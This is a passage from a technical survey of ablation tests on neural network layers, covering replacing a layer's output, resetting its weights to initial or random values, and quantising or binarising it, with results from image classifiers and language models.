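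The sharper result is not necessarily more accurate. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each group of layers so that the restored model lost as little probability as possible. This probably explains some of the higher peak, but it cannot easily explain the lower values for layers 15 to 23. Noise also removed less information to begin with, cutting the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constant cut it to 8.7%.

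A drawback of resampling is that one random draw may be unrepresentative. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model with outputs from 15 other prompts about facts. They then measured how much the ablated layer still contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer. The contribution averaged close to zero over the 15 prompts, as intended, but varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and they concluded that resampling requires a fairly large sample. This matters most when a tester wants to explain a single answer, because a score averaged over thousands of examples already averages over many draws.

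Replacing a layer's output with its mean, or with its output for another example, doesn't remove information that every example in the dataset shares. If every test example is a French sentence and the layer's output encodes that the text is French, both replacements encode it too, so the test can't show what damage losing it would cause. A tester can include such shared information by taking the mean or the other examples from a broader collection of text, but this makes the mismatch larger.

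### Giving the layer untrained weights

All these methods stop the layer from responding to the input. To find out what the layer learned, a tester can instead undo its training and let it keep responding. Zhang and colleagues introduced two ways of doing this. Let $\theta_\ell^0$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ before training and $\theta_\ell^T$ its weights after training.

- **Re-initialisation** replaces $\theta_\ell^T$ with $\theta_\ell^0$, the layer's own starting weights.
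- **Re-randomisation** replaces $\theta_\ell^T$ with a fresh random draw from the distribution that supplied the starting weights.

Zhang and colleagues also saved the weights after each pass through the training data, so they could reset a layer to any earlier stage.

They call a layer critical if resetting it greatly reduces performance. They first called the other layers "ambient", then "robust" in the 2022 journal version. They set no numerical threshold because they found the contrast between the two kinds sharp enough without one.

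The small digit-recognition network still worked when any one layer above the first was re-initialised, but not when it was re-randomised, as with the third hidden layer. It failed when the first layer was reset in either way. When Zhang and colleagues made the hidden layers wider, the layers above the first became more robust. The trend was similar but weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify. They concluded that a large network trained on an easy task depends on the trained weights of only a few layers.

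How far a layer's weights move during training does not reliably show whether the layer is critical, so measuring that distance cannot replace resetting the layer. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance in two ways and found no clear relationship between it and how critical a layer was in the digit network. According to the abstract of the journal version, robust layers often hardly change, in which case resetting them undoes very little. But *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies re-initialisation to agents trained in varied simulations, reports that in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot, yet resetting them did little harm.

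### Results for VGG and ResNet

Zhang and colleagues found that more layers were critical in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 than in the digit network. These layers were again near the input, and the upper layers were robust.

In residual networks, the critical layers were spread out. A ResNet consists of several stages, each a series of blocks. From one stage to the next, the image shrinks and the number of channels grows, so the skip path in each stage's first block has to convert its input to the new dimensions. These first blocks tended to be the critical ones, so each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG network.

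The other blocks have an ordinary residual connection. Those that survived re-initialisation also survived re-randomisation, unlike the final linear layer, which survived only with its own starting weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the residual connection contributes much more to the result than these blocks do, which fits the finding that a residual network often still works with one block removed. The result also depends on the task, as many such blocks became sensitive on ImageNet in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

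The table gives error rates in percent from the 2019 version. The column for one reset block shows the mean and standard deviation over all blocks except the first of each stage. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks, either freezing all those blocks at their random starting weights or leaving them out.

| Dataset | Network | Intact | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks left out |
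|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

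The average damage from resetting one block falls as the network gets deeper, from 3.80 points in ResNet-50 to 0.68 in ResNet-152, both on ImageNet. These averages leave out the first ones, where the critical blocks tended to be, so they understate how much damage a reset can do.

The error with the blocks left out is the same at all three depths, presumably because the same small network remains, with one block per stage. On CIFAR-10 that small network did almost as well as the full networks. On ImageNet it did much worse, and Zhang and colleagues inferred that the frozen random blocks were useful there. Their figures for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 support this, but ResNet-50 had a higher error with frozen blocks than without them.

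Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without weight decay, which keeps weights small, and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Using both would have lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from about 35% to 25%. When they added these methods, layers still divided into critical and robust ones, but in some of those networks, resetting a layer to the weights it had after one pass through the training data did more harm than resetting it to its starting weights. They suggest that early training makes large changes which later training rebalances. The damage from a reset therefore doesn't measure how much of the layer's training the reset undid.

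### Resetting many layers together

Layers that are robust when re-initialised one at a time are generally not robust when re-initialised together. When Zhang and colleagues re-initialised every block after the first in each stage of a deep ResNet, it performed poorly on CIFAR-10, although ResNet-18 performed fairly well. Re-initialising every other block of ResNet-152 worked much better, and in favourable cases they could re-initialise about half the layers together. They found the better groupings by trying several, so re-initialising an arbitrary half of the layers may not work as well.

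In another experiment, they trained a residual network with four stages of four blocks, in which every block had an ordinary residual connection. For each evaluation, they picked one block in each stage at random and gave it random weights. Replacing this quarter of the blocks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.08% to 88.24%.

### What re-initialisation isolates

Training changes a layer's weights by $\delta_\ell = \theta_\ell^T - \theta_\ell^0$. Re-initialisation removes this change and nothing else, so the damage is

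$$D(\ell) = S(\dots, \theta_\ell^0 + \delta_\ell, \dots) - S(\dots, \theta_\ell^0, \dots),$$

with every other layer in its trained state. If $D(\ell)$ is close to zero, the rest of the trained network can do the task without what training changed in layer $\ell$.

A network may still use a layer that can be reset to its starting weights without harming performance. With those weights the layer still transforms its input, and the random mixture it produces can keep most of the information in that input. The digit network kept working when an upper hidden layer was reset this way but failed when the layer was given fresh random weights, so it clearly depended on these layers. Deleting one would break the network, but an engineer could store the random seed that generated its starting weights instead of storing its trained weights.

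A layer may have learned something even if the network still performs well after the layer is replaced. Another layer may provide the same information, or the task may not require it.

A large drop in performance after a layer is reset also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, which is 0 or 1, by a single weight. Training raises that weight from 1 to 3, and the next layer checks whether the result exceeds 2. Resetting the weight to 1 makes the network give the same answer for both inputs. The network needs what the layer learned, but the layer learned only to make the signal large enough for the next layer. Saying that the layer stores the difference between the two inputs would be misleading, because that difference was already present in the layer's input.

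A tester who downloads a finished language model may not have its starting weights, and a new set of random weights is no substitute. If the model has been fine-tuned, the tester can instead restore one layer's weights from before fine-tuning. Any drop in performance then reflects what fine-tuning changed in that layer, not what the layer learned earlier.

Re-initialisation compares only the trained weights with the starting weights. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) developed a graded measure from the same idea in *The Intriguing Role of Module Criticality in the Generalization of Deep Networks*. They move the weights of a module (a layer or a residual block) along the straight line from their trained values back towards their starting values, and add random noise at points along the way. A module has low criticality if its weights can be moved most of the way back, with a lot of noise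 added there, while the loss stays below a chosen limit.

Chatterji and colleagues' criticality measure involves moving a layer's weights gradually from their trained values back towards their initial ones. This distinguishes a layer that fails as soon as its weights move from one that fails only at the end, whereas a plain reset could give both the same score. The researchers wanted to explain why some network designs perform better than others on new data, and they report that criticality does this where earlier measures fail. Like re-initialisation, the test keeps the other layers in their trained state, so low criticality does not show that the network could do without the layer.

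### Which replacement to use

If a tester can try only one replacement for an output, the mean is usually the best choice because it takes little compute and avoids the worst mismatches caused by zero. Optimal ablation is better when there is enough data to fit the constant on some examples and measure the damage on others. Zero is the right choice when the plan is to delete the layer. For the weights, it is worth running both re-initialisation and re-randomisation whenever a copy of the starting weights exists, because a difference between the results shows that the other layers have adapted to this layer's particular random starting weights.

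| Replacement | Question it answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output | Can the network work if someone deletes the layer? | Treating a layer that supplies only a constant as a source of information |
| Mean output | Does the network need the way the layer's output varies across this dataset? | Blaming the layer for damage caused by an average it never produces; missing information that all the examples share |
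| Output from another input | What happens if the layer reports on the wrong input? | Reading harm from false information as harm from missing information; using too few draws |
| Output from a matched counterfactual input | Does the network need the particular detail that the tester changed? | Forgetting that the replacement still carries the rest of the input |
| Optimal constant | How well can the unchanged remaining layers do with no information from this layer? | Fitting and scoring on the same examples; assuming that the remaining damage is all due to lost information |
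| The layer's own starting weights | Does the task depend on what training changed in this layer? | Concluding that a layer which survives is unused |
| Fresh random weights | Does the network need this layer's particular weights, whether learned or random? | Concluding that a layer which fails must have learned something |

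## Quantising or binarising a layer

A layer with quantised or binarised weights still responds to its input, so the resulting drop in performance shows how much the network relies on the detail that rounding discards.

### The rounding formula

A weight stored in $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values. The simplest method spaces these values evenly, a distance $s$ apart, and moves each weight to the nearest one:

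$$\hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right).$$

The computer stores a whole number for each weight and one copy of the scale factor $s$. At 4 bits the whole numbers run from −8 to 7, and the clip function moves anything outside that range to the nearer end. A common choice for $b$ bits is $s = \max_i |w_i| / (2^{b-1}-1)$, which makes the highest whole number represent the largest absolute value among the weights.

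Take four weights, $w = (0.8, -0.1, 0.3, -0.4)$, whose squares add up to 0.90. At 4 bits, $s$ is about 0.114 and the weights become roughly (0.80, −0.11, 0.34, −0.46), with a total squared error of only 0.005. At 2 bits, $s$ is 0.8 and they become (0.8, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.26. The one large weight stretches the spacing so far that the other three round to zero. (The weight −0.4 lies exactly halfway between two values in both cases, and the error is the same whichever way it goes.)

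At one bit, the formula would allow only −1 and 0, so no weight could be positive. Binarisation uses −1 and +1 instead, which requires a different way of choosing the scale.

### The best one-bit approximation

Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived the choice of signs and scale that stays closest to the original weights. Let $w$ be a list of $n$ weights, and approximate it by $aB$, where every $B_i$ is −1 or +1 and $a$ is a positive scale factor. Because $B_i^2 = 1$, the squared error is

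$$\lVert w - aB \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 - 2a \sum_i w_i B_i + n a^2 .$$

Only the middle term depends on the signs. It reduces the error most when every product $w_i B_i$ is positive, so the best choice is $B_i = \text{sign}(w_i)$, and the sum becomes $\sum_i |w_i|$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero then gives

$$a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |w_i| .$$

So each weight keeps its sign and takes the average size. The squared error that remains is $\lVert w \rVert^2 - na^2$.

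For the four weights above, $a$ is 0.4. The table compares this approximation with some alternatives.

| Replacement for (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4) | Values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Signs times the mean size | (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | 0.26 |
| Signs times the largest size | (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.90 |
| Signs without a scale | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.70 |
| Zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.90 |

Unscaled signs (+1 or −1) are much further from the original weights than zeros are. Signs multiplied by any scale more than twice the mean absolute weight are also further away than zeros. Binarising a layer without the right scale factor may therefore distort it more than deleting it would. The best one-bit version does as well here as the 2-bit version did, because its scale doesn't depend on the largest weight alone.

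Binarisation loses a fraction $1 - (\text{mean } |w|)^2 / \text{mean}(w^2)$ of the squared size. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $|w|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the loss is $1 - 2/\pi$, about 36%, for every such layer regardless of $\sigma$.

This share is only a rough guide to the damage, since two layers that each lose 36% can be harmed to very different degrees. In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) approximate the effect of one weight's rounding error on the loss as the product of three numbers: the size of the error, the size of the input the weight multiplies, and how strongly the loss responds to the output the weight feeds. They found that the sensitive weights in the language model Gemma2-9B were concentrated in a few rows and columns of each matrix.

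### Settings that change the result

"We binarised layer 12" can describe many different experiments, and rounding the activations as well as the weights makes a large difference to accuracy. Rastegari and colleagues trained binary versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. *RedBit* (2023) gives the ImageNet accuracies as 56.6% at full precision, 56.8% with binary weights, and 44.2% with binary weights and inputs. The binary results, like the ResNet-18 figures from Qin and colleagues, come from networks trained with the binarisation in place. Rounding the activations discards information about the current input, so a tester who wants to know about the weights should round only the weights.

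Papers on language models use labels such as W2A4, meaning 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations. These labels may not cover the whole model. *LBLLM* (2026), for example, keeps the normalisation steps and the embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers, at high precision.

Another setting is whether a scale factor is shared by a whole layer, one filter, as in *XNOR-Net*, or a small group of weights. Small groups fit the original weights better but take more storage. With binary weights, one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 1.125 bits, as in the binary format in *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026).

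The error also depends on how the weights are grouped. In the example, giving the first two weights one scale and the last two another lowers the squared error only from 0.26 to 0.25. Grouping the two largest weights together and the two smallest together lowers it to 0.10, but requires an extra bit per weight to record its group. *LBLLM* points out that this amounts to two bits per weight, since a weight can now take four values.

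*All for 1-Bit* counts everything that published binarisation methods store, including such extras, and reports 2.51 bits per weight for ARB-LLM, 2.88 for BiLLM and 3.25 for HBLLM. If a layer still works after one of these methods, the test does not show whether the signs and a few scales alone would be enough.

The rounding method can also change the signs of some weights. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds some weights and then adjusts the others to compensate for the error. An adjusted weight may cross zero before it is rounded, so its final sign may differ from its trained sign. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that this compensation becomes much less accurate at one bit. Taking the signs directly from the trained weights, with the mean absolute value as the scale, gives a cleaner test of what the original signs can do.

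In image classifiers, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights have changed. A tester can recompute them by running training data through the binarised network, which corrects the scale of each channel's output. Plain signs may then work about as well as scaled ones. Without this step, some of the lost accuracy comes from activations of the wrong size and could be recovered without changing the weights. The scores with and without recomputed averages are both worth reporting.

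Retraining makes the result harder to interpret for the same reason it does after removal, even if only the scales change. *All for 1-Bit* froze all the signs in a compressed LLaMA-3.2-3B and tuned only the scales to match the original model's predictions, which reduced perplexity from 41.34 to 30.47.

### Three designs for a layer test

Let $S(A)$ be the network's score when the layers in the set $A$ have low-precision weights and the others keep their original ones. A tester can measure the effect of layer $\ell$ in three ways:

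- **Lower one layer:** start from the precise network and round only layer $\ell$. The damage is $S(\varnothing) - S(\{\ell\})$.
- **Restore one layer:** start from a network in which every layer has low precision and give layer $\ell$ its original weights back. The gain is $S(\text{all except } \ell) - S(\text{all})$.
- **Lower all layers up to $k$:** round layer 1, then layers 1 and 2, and so on. The extra damage when layer $\ell$ joins is $S(\{1,\dots,\ell-1\}) - S(\{1,\dots,\ell\})$.

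The three designs usually give different numbers, because the effects of the layers don't add up. Suppose a two-layer network scores 90% when intact, 80% with either layer rounded and 20% with both rounded. Rounding one layer while the other is intact lowers the score by 10 points, while restoring one layer when both are rounded raises it by 60. In the cumulative design, rounding layer 1 lowers the score by 10 points, and then rounding layer 2 lowers it by another 60. The layers are interchangeable, so this difference comes only from the order in which the tester rounded them.

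Interactions of this kind arise because a rounded layer passes its errors on to later layers. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) studies 3-bit Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and splits the error in the activations after each layer into the error carried over from earlier layers, the error added by rounding the current layer, and an interaction between the two. A layer can also amplify or shrink the error that reaches it, so rounding a layer may look harmful in a cumulative test partly because the layer amplifies earlier errors.

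*SliderQuant* (2026) runs both the single-layer and the cumulative test on Llama and Qwen models with 4-bit weights and activations, so the two tests can be compared. Running the cumulative test from the other end is also a useful check. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reduces precision in the first $k$ layers and, separately, in the last $k$, though it rounds cached attention keys and values, not weights, to 3 bits. If a layer stands out in only one direction, the order probably explains much of its effect.

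Li and colleagues used the restoring design to check a way of estimating sensitivity without testing each layer separately. The estimate multiplies the change in a layer's weights by the gradient of the loss. The estimates did not rank the layers meaningfully when the gradient came from the full-precision model. Taking it from the quantised model put the layers in the right order but overstated the size of the effects. Li and colleagues explain that a layer's sensitivity depends on the precision of all the others, so measurements near the original model can mislead an engineer who plans to compress the whole network.

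That argument applies to compression. A tester who wants to know what the original network relies on should lower the precision of one layer at a time, because the other layers stay unchanged. Restoring one layer at a time can also fail if the low-precision network performs at chance, since restoring a single layer may not improve the score and every layer will then look unimportant.

*All for 1-Bit* averages over the order in which layers are lowered. The researchers lower the precision of a language model's layers one at a time in a random order, record how much the loss rises at each step, and repeat this with new orders. A layer's average rise estimates its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result. In the two-layer example, each layer would get 35 points, which together account for the full drop of 70. The estimates for Qwen3-8B stabilised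 after about 60 orders. For a 32-layer model, 60 orders would take around 1,900 scoring runs, compared with 33 for lowering each layer on its own. The average also mixes a layer's effect in a nearly intact network with its effect in a badly degraded one, so it's better suited to allocating bits among layers than to finding what the intact network uses.

### What survival shows

If binarising a layer barely lowers the score on a task, the exact sizes of that layer's weights matter little for the task. Their signs and the layer's scale factors are enough when the other layers keep their original precision.

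A layer can still hold a lot of information even if the network works after the layer is binarised. A layer with a million weights keeps a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, enough for 125,000 characters of plain text. If the weights had 16 bits each, the test shows that the network can work without about 15 of them, but everything the layer learned could still be in the remaining bit of each weight.

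It also does not mean that those million bits came from training. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a transformer from scratch and tracked how many weights had a different sign from their starting one. The share typically stayed well below the half we would expect if the final signs were unrelated to the starting ones. They also compared the signs in three trained models, including ResNet18 and the language model TinyLlama, with random signs, and found almost the same statistical properties. They concluded that most of the sign pattern is left over from the random starting weights.

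Even a small proportion of sign changes can carry a lot of information. If training flips 100,000 of a million signs, recording which ones can take up to about 469,000 bits. A random sign that never changes may also become useful when other weights adapt to it, as happened in the digit network that worked with a layer's own starting weights but not with fresh ones. The binarised layer's signs therefore mix what the layer learned with what it started with. A tester who has the starting weights can separate the two to some extent by giving the binarised layer its starting signs and testing again. If the score stays the same, the task did not depend on the signs that training changed.

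### Comparing binarisation with removal

The effect of binarising a layer is easier to interpret alongside a removal test on the same layer, using the same data and score, without retraining. Each combination of results has several possible explanations.

| | Binarisation does little harm | Binarisation does much harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal does little harm** | The task doesn't need the layer, or other layers can cover for it. Its weights may still hold something that another task needs. | The network can do without the layer's output but cannot cope with a distorted version. The scale may be wrong, or the errors may fall on a few very large inputs. |
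| **Removal does much harm** | The network needs the layer, and its signs and scales are enough. They may hold learned information, or the layer may only supply a constant or pass a signal on. | The network needs the layer. It may depend on the exact sizes of the weights, or any error of this size might do the same damage. |

If removing a layer is harmless but binarising it is not, the scale is the first thing to check. With the best scale, the binarised weights are closer to the original weights than zeros are, unless the original weights are all zero. It is therefore surprising when binarisation does more damage than removal, but this can happen if the errors point in a direction to which later layers are especially sensitive.

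The most interesting layers for locating knowledge are those that the network needs but that still work when binarised. Together, the two tests show that a coarse version of such a layer is enough, but they don't identify what the layer does.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

The idea that the signs of the weights carry much of the information a network needs is at least a decade old. Rastegari and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing the weights in the fully connected layers of an ImageNet classifier to their signs lowered accuracy by less than 10%.

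Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016) tested this more widely in *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*. They trained eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, then changed the weights of all the layers at once, without further training. In one test they kept only the signs of the weights, and in another they rounded each weight to one of three values, with zero in the middle. The table gives error rates in percent.

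| How they trained the network | Original weights | Signs | Three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.35 | 14.92 | 90.0 |
| Weights kept within fixed limits | 9.97 | 11.32 | 11.2 |
| Fixed limits, and signs used during training | 10.64 | 9.95 | 10.4 |

Both tests used the largest weight in the layer as the scale, which can move the weights further than setting them to zero would. But Merolla and colleagues recomputed the batch normalisation each time, which probably prevented much of the damage.

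The ordinary network did far worse with three values than with two, falling to chance. Rounding to three values sets every weight smaller in magnitude than half the largest to zero. If a few weights were much larger than the rest, this would have set nearly the whole layer to zero, whereas the sign test kept the sign of every weight. Allowing more values therefore does not always disturb a layer less.

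The result for ordinary training did not carry over to ImageNet. An AlexNet trained without limits on its weights did much worse after binarisation. With limits, the top-5 error rose only from 35% to 40.5%, but the network without limits had an error of 28.1% before any distortion. A downloaded CIFAR-10 classifier was also sensitive to the distortions. Whether a network survives distortion depends heavily on how it was trained, so different results for two networks need not mean that they store information differently.

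Merolla and colleagues also found that networks which tolerated binarisation tolerated other disturbances. One still had an error of only 11% after they added random noise to every weight. They report that 0.68 bits of information per weight remained, which implies that the variance of the noise was about 64% of the variance of the weights. Binarising normally distributed weights loses only 36%. Such a network may therefore survive binarisation more because it tolerates errors in general than because signs are special.

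In *Iterative Training*, Lan (2021) tested the individual layers of an $L$-layer network by training $L$ separate copies, each with a different layer binarised, and ranking the layers by the copies' error. Because each copy is trained with its binary layer in place, the test measures how well a network can learn to compensate for a binary layer.

Lan then trained networks in which the layers became binary one at a time, starting with the least sensitive. This order gave lower error than going from input to output on two VGG networks and an ImageNet ResNet, but input-to-output order worked better on ResNet-20. Lan suggests that layers may interact, which a ranking made by testing one layer at a time would miss. Even when going from input to output, binarising the layers gradually gave a nine-layer VGG an error of about 10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28% when every layer was binary from the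 start.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that signs also matter at the start of training. In a lottery-ticket experiment, researchers train a network, delete the smaller weights, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. The remaining network usually learns well from those values but badly from new random ones. Zhou and colleagues found that new values worked much better if each weight kept its original starting sign, even when all the surviving weights in a layer were set to the same size.

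"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" also tested networks without a second round of training. It gave all the starting weights the same magnitude, kept their signs, and deleted those that had ended training small or with a different sign. The resulting networks reached up to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The signs came from random initialisation, and training determined only which weights were deleted, so the experiment does not show that signs store what a network learns.

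### Binarising trained language models

Reducing all of a large language model's layers to one bit by simple rounding severely harms its performance. In *All for 1-Bit*, this raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B from 6.14 to about 2.6 million and lowered its average accuracy on seven language tasks from 72.5% to 25.8%. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits usually does little harm. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports typical losses of 1–4%, with exceptions such as a 14% drop for 4-bit Llama-2-7B on a test of recognising toxic text.

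The collapse of the whole model does not show that any one layer would fail by itself, since errors build up across layers, or that one bit per weight is too little. *All for 1-Bit* proposes a method that approximates each weight matrix by multiplying two matrices of signs, together with some scales. The method searches for suitable signs instead of taking them from the original weights. With it, LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 22.18 and an average accuracy of 45.5%, also at one bit per weight. This result shows that one bit per weight can store a usable approximation of the model, but it reveals little about the signs that training produced.

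Other comparisons confirm that the result depends heavily on the method. *Progressive Binarization with Semi-Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) removes half the weights of LLaMA-1-7B and binarises the rest, reaching a perplexity of 10.78. An earlier method that also removed half the weights gave 31.72. The difference comes from the choice of method, so the higher figure can't be attributed to the layers themselves.

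*All for 1-Bit* (2026) finds that layers differ in how much precision they need. Dividing a fixed storage budget among the layers of LLaMA-3.2-3B according to their sensitivity lowered perplexity from 30.47 to 25.52, which is good evidence that the differences are real and useful for compression.

Li and colleagues argue that whole layers are too coarse a unit for allocating bits in language models, because each layer has millions of weights and only a few are very sensitive. A layer may therefore fail a binarisation test because of a handful of rows or columns. A tester can check this by keeping those at full precision and binarising the rest. If the damage disappears, the failure came from that small part, and it would be too broad to conclude that the whole layer needs precise weights.

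### Networks trained with one-bit weights

Some language models are trained with one-bit weights from the start. The best known is BitNet, which the survey *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025) describes as the starting point for most work on binary language models. BitNet replaces the ordinary matrix multiplications in a transformer with versions whose weights are all −1 or +1, apart from scaling. During training, the computer keeps a precise copy of each weight so that small updates can accumulate, but uses only the sign to calculate the output. It can discard the precise copies afterwards.

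A binarisation test would change nothing in such a layer, because its weights are already binary. The tester would have to remove the layer, reset it or flip some of its signs instead. The other layers in these networks have also adapted to binary weights, so the results cannot replace a test on an ordinary network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *pQuant* that BitNet keeps 90.1% of full-precision performance on a range of tasks, while BiLLM, which binarises a finished model, keeps 61.2%.

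Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared the sensitivity of individual weights in BitNet-3B and an ordinary LLaMA-3 model. They estimated how much a layer's output would change if one weight became zero and the other weights adjusted to make up for it as well as possible. For weight $w_{ij}$ and a matrix of inputs $X$, this is proportional to

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}} .$$

In LLaMA-3, a small share of the weights were far more sensitive than the rest. In BitNet, sensitivity was nearly uniform across weights. The paper calls this "parameter democratization" and suggests that it may limit how well binary models perform.

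Some of this uniformity follows from the formula. In a binary matrix with one scale, $w_{ij}^2$ is the same for every weight, so the measure can vary only with the input $j$, however much each weight's output matters to the rest of the network. The comparison also covers only the final feed-forward layer of each model, so it can't show whether the layers of a binary model differ from one another.

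Zhang, Liu and colleagues then added a small 8-bit part to each feed-forward layer, with 4–5% of the model's weights, and reported 32% lower perplexity than the best earlier one-bit models. This fits their explanation, but the extra precision might have helped even if uniform sensitivity was not the problem.

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested whether binary weights lead a network to a different solution. The task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112. Earlier researchers had found that a small transformer solves it by turning the numbers into rotations and combining them. Li trained a one-layer binary transformer of the same size and found signs of a similar method, with a few frequencies standing out in the network's embeddings and outputs. The pattern was noisier than in the full-precision network, and a network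 with three possible values per weight fell between the two.

Li hoped that binary weights would produce a simpler solution that was easier to understand, but the results don't support this. They do suggest that a binary layer can take part in a fairly intricate calculation. However, Li kept the embeddings and the final output layer at full precision because the network would not train otherwise. Some of the clearest evidence for the rotation method comes from those embeddings. Li also says that the experiment does not settle exactly which method the binary network learned.

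## Why the first and last layers often look most important

When testers round the weights of one layer at a time, performance often drops most for layers near the input, and sometimes for those near the output too. This can happen because early errors pass through more of the network, or because some layers are harder to round than others, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that these layers store the most knowledge.

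"First layer" and "last layer" also mean different things in different models. An image classifier's first layer takes the pixels as input. In most tests on language models, the first layer is the first transformer layer after the embeddings, and the last layer is the transformer layer before the output matrix that produces word predictions. The practice of keeping a classifier's first and last layers at high precision therefore applies to different parts from the ones these tests round.

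### Depth profiles from 2026

In 2026, several groups measured how sensitivity varies with depth, mostly to decide which parts of a language model need more bits. *MXSens* (Harma, Chakraborty et al., 2026) rounded one weight matrix at a time and recorded how much the model's final output changed. *QuBLAST* (Wickramasinghe, Muthuvelan et al., 2026) rounded the weights of a whole transformer layer and recorded the loss on Wikipedia text. The table lists their results with those of three other studies.

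| Study | Change | Measure | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SliderQuant* | One layer's weights and activations to 4 bits | Perplexity | First and last, in Llama and Qwen2.5 models |
| Harma and colleagues | One weight matrix at a time to a 4-bit format | Squared change in the final output | Early in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B; middle in Qwen1.5-7B |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | One layer's weights to between 2 and 10 bits | Loss | Layers 0 to 2 at the lowest precisions, in Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Falcon H1R-7B |
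| Li and colleagues | One layer restored from 3 to 16 bits, with the rest at 3 | Loss | Near the start, the end or both in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B; a very different pattern in Gemma2-9B |
| *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* | One layer's weights, or those of all layers up to a given one, to 4 bits | Facts recalled | Early in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B; no clear peak in Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B |

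*SliderQuant* shows the clearest pattern. Rounding the first or last layer did more harm than rounding any other layer, with three different rounding methods. The researchers suggest that the first layer extracts basic features and the last forms the final abstraction. That may be true, but rounding the layers does not test it.

The other studies give weaker evidence that the last layer is especially important. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the final layers were sensitive in several models, though generally less so than the first few. Li and colleagues estimated that sensitivity in a 3-bit Llama3-8B was highest in the second and last layers, not the first. Giving the most sensitive parts of the model more bits made these peaks much smaller, so the peaks depended on how the bits were divided as well as on the layers themselves.

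### Reducing the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* gives figures for the early layers. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on short factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence naming a country's capital, and kept the 7,777 facts that the original model completed correctly. With every layer at 4 bits, the model still completed 5,661 of them correctly and failed on the other 2,116.

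They then reduced layer 0 to 2 bits, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, leaving all later layers at 16 bits. The table shows the percentage of facts that the model still got right. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

| Layers at 2 bits | Facts the 4-bit model knew | Facts the 4-bit model lost | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 65.47 | 15.03 | 51.7 |
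| 0–1 | 41.65 | 5.29 | 31.8 |
| 0–2 | 24.66 | 2.50 | 18.6 |
| 0–3 | 10.72 | 1.04 | 8.1 |
| 0–5 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

Reducing only layer 0 to 2 bits made the model lose 48% of its facts, even though the other 31 layers were intact. Reducing every layer to 4 bits made it lose 27%.

These figures do not show that layer 0 is special, because the next three layers did at least as much proportional harm, although their input was already damaged. Among the facts the 4-bit model knew, layer 0 removed 35% of the correct answers. Layer 1 then removed 36% of those that remained, layer 2 removed 41% and layer 3 removed 57%. The researchers also reduced single layers to 2 bits while leaving the rest of the network intact, and they report catastrophic drops for early layers, especially in Llama and Mistral. This is better evidence that the early layers are important.

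### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

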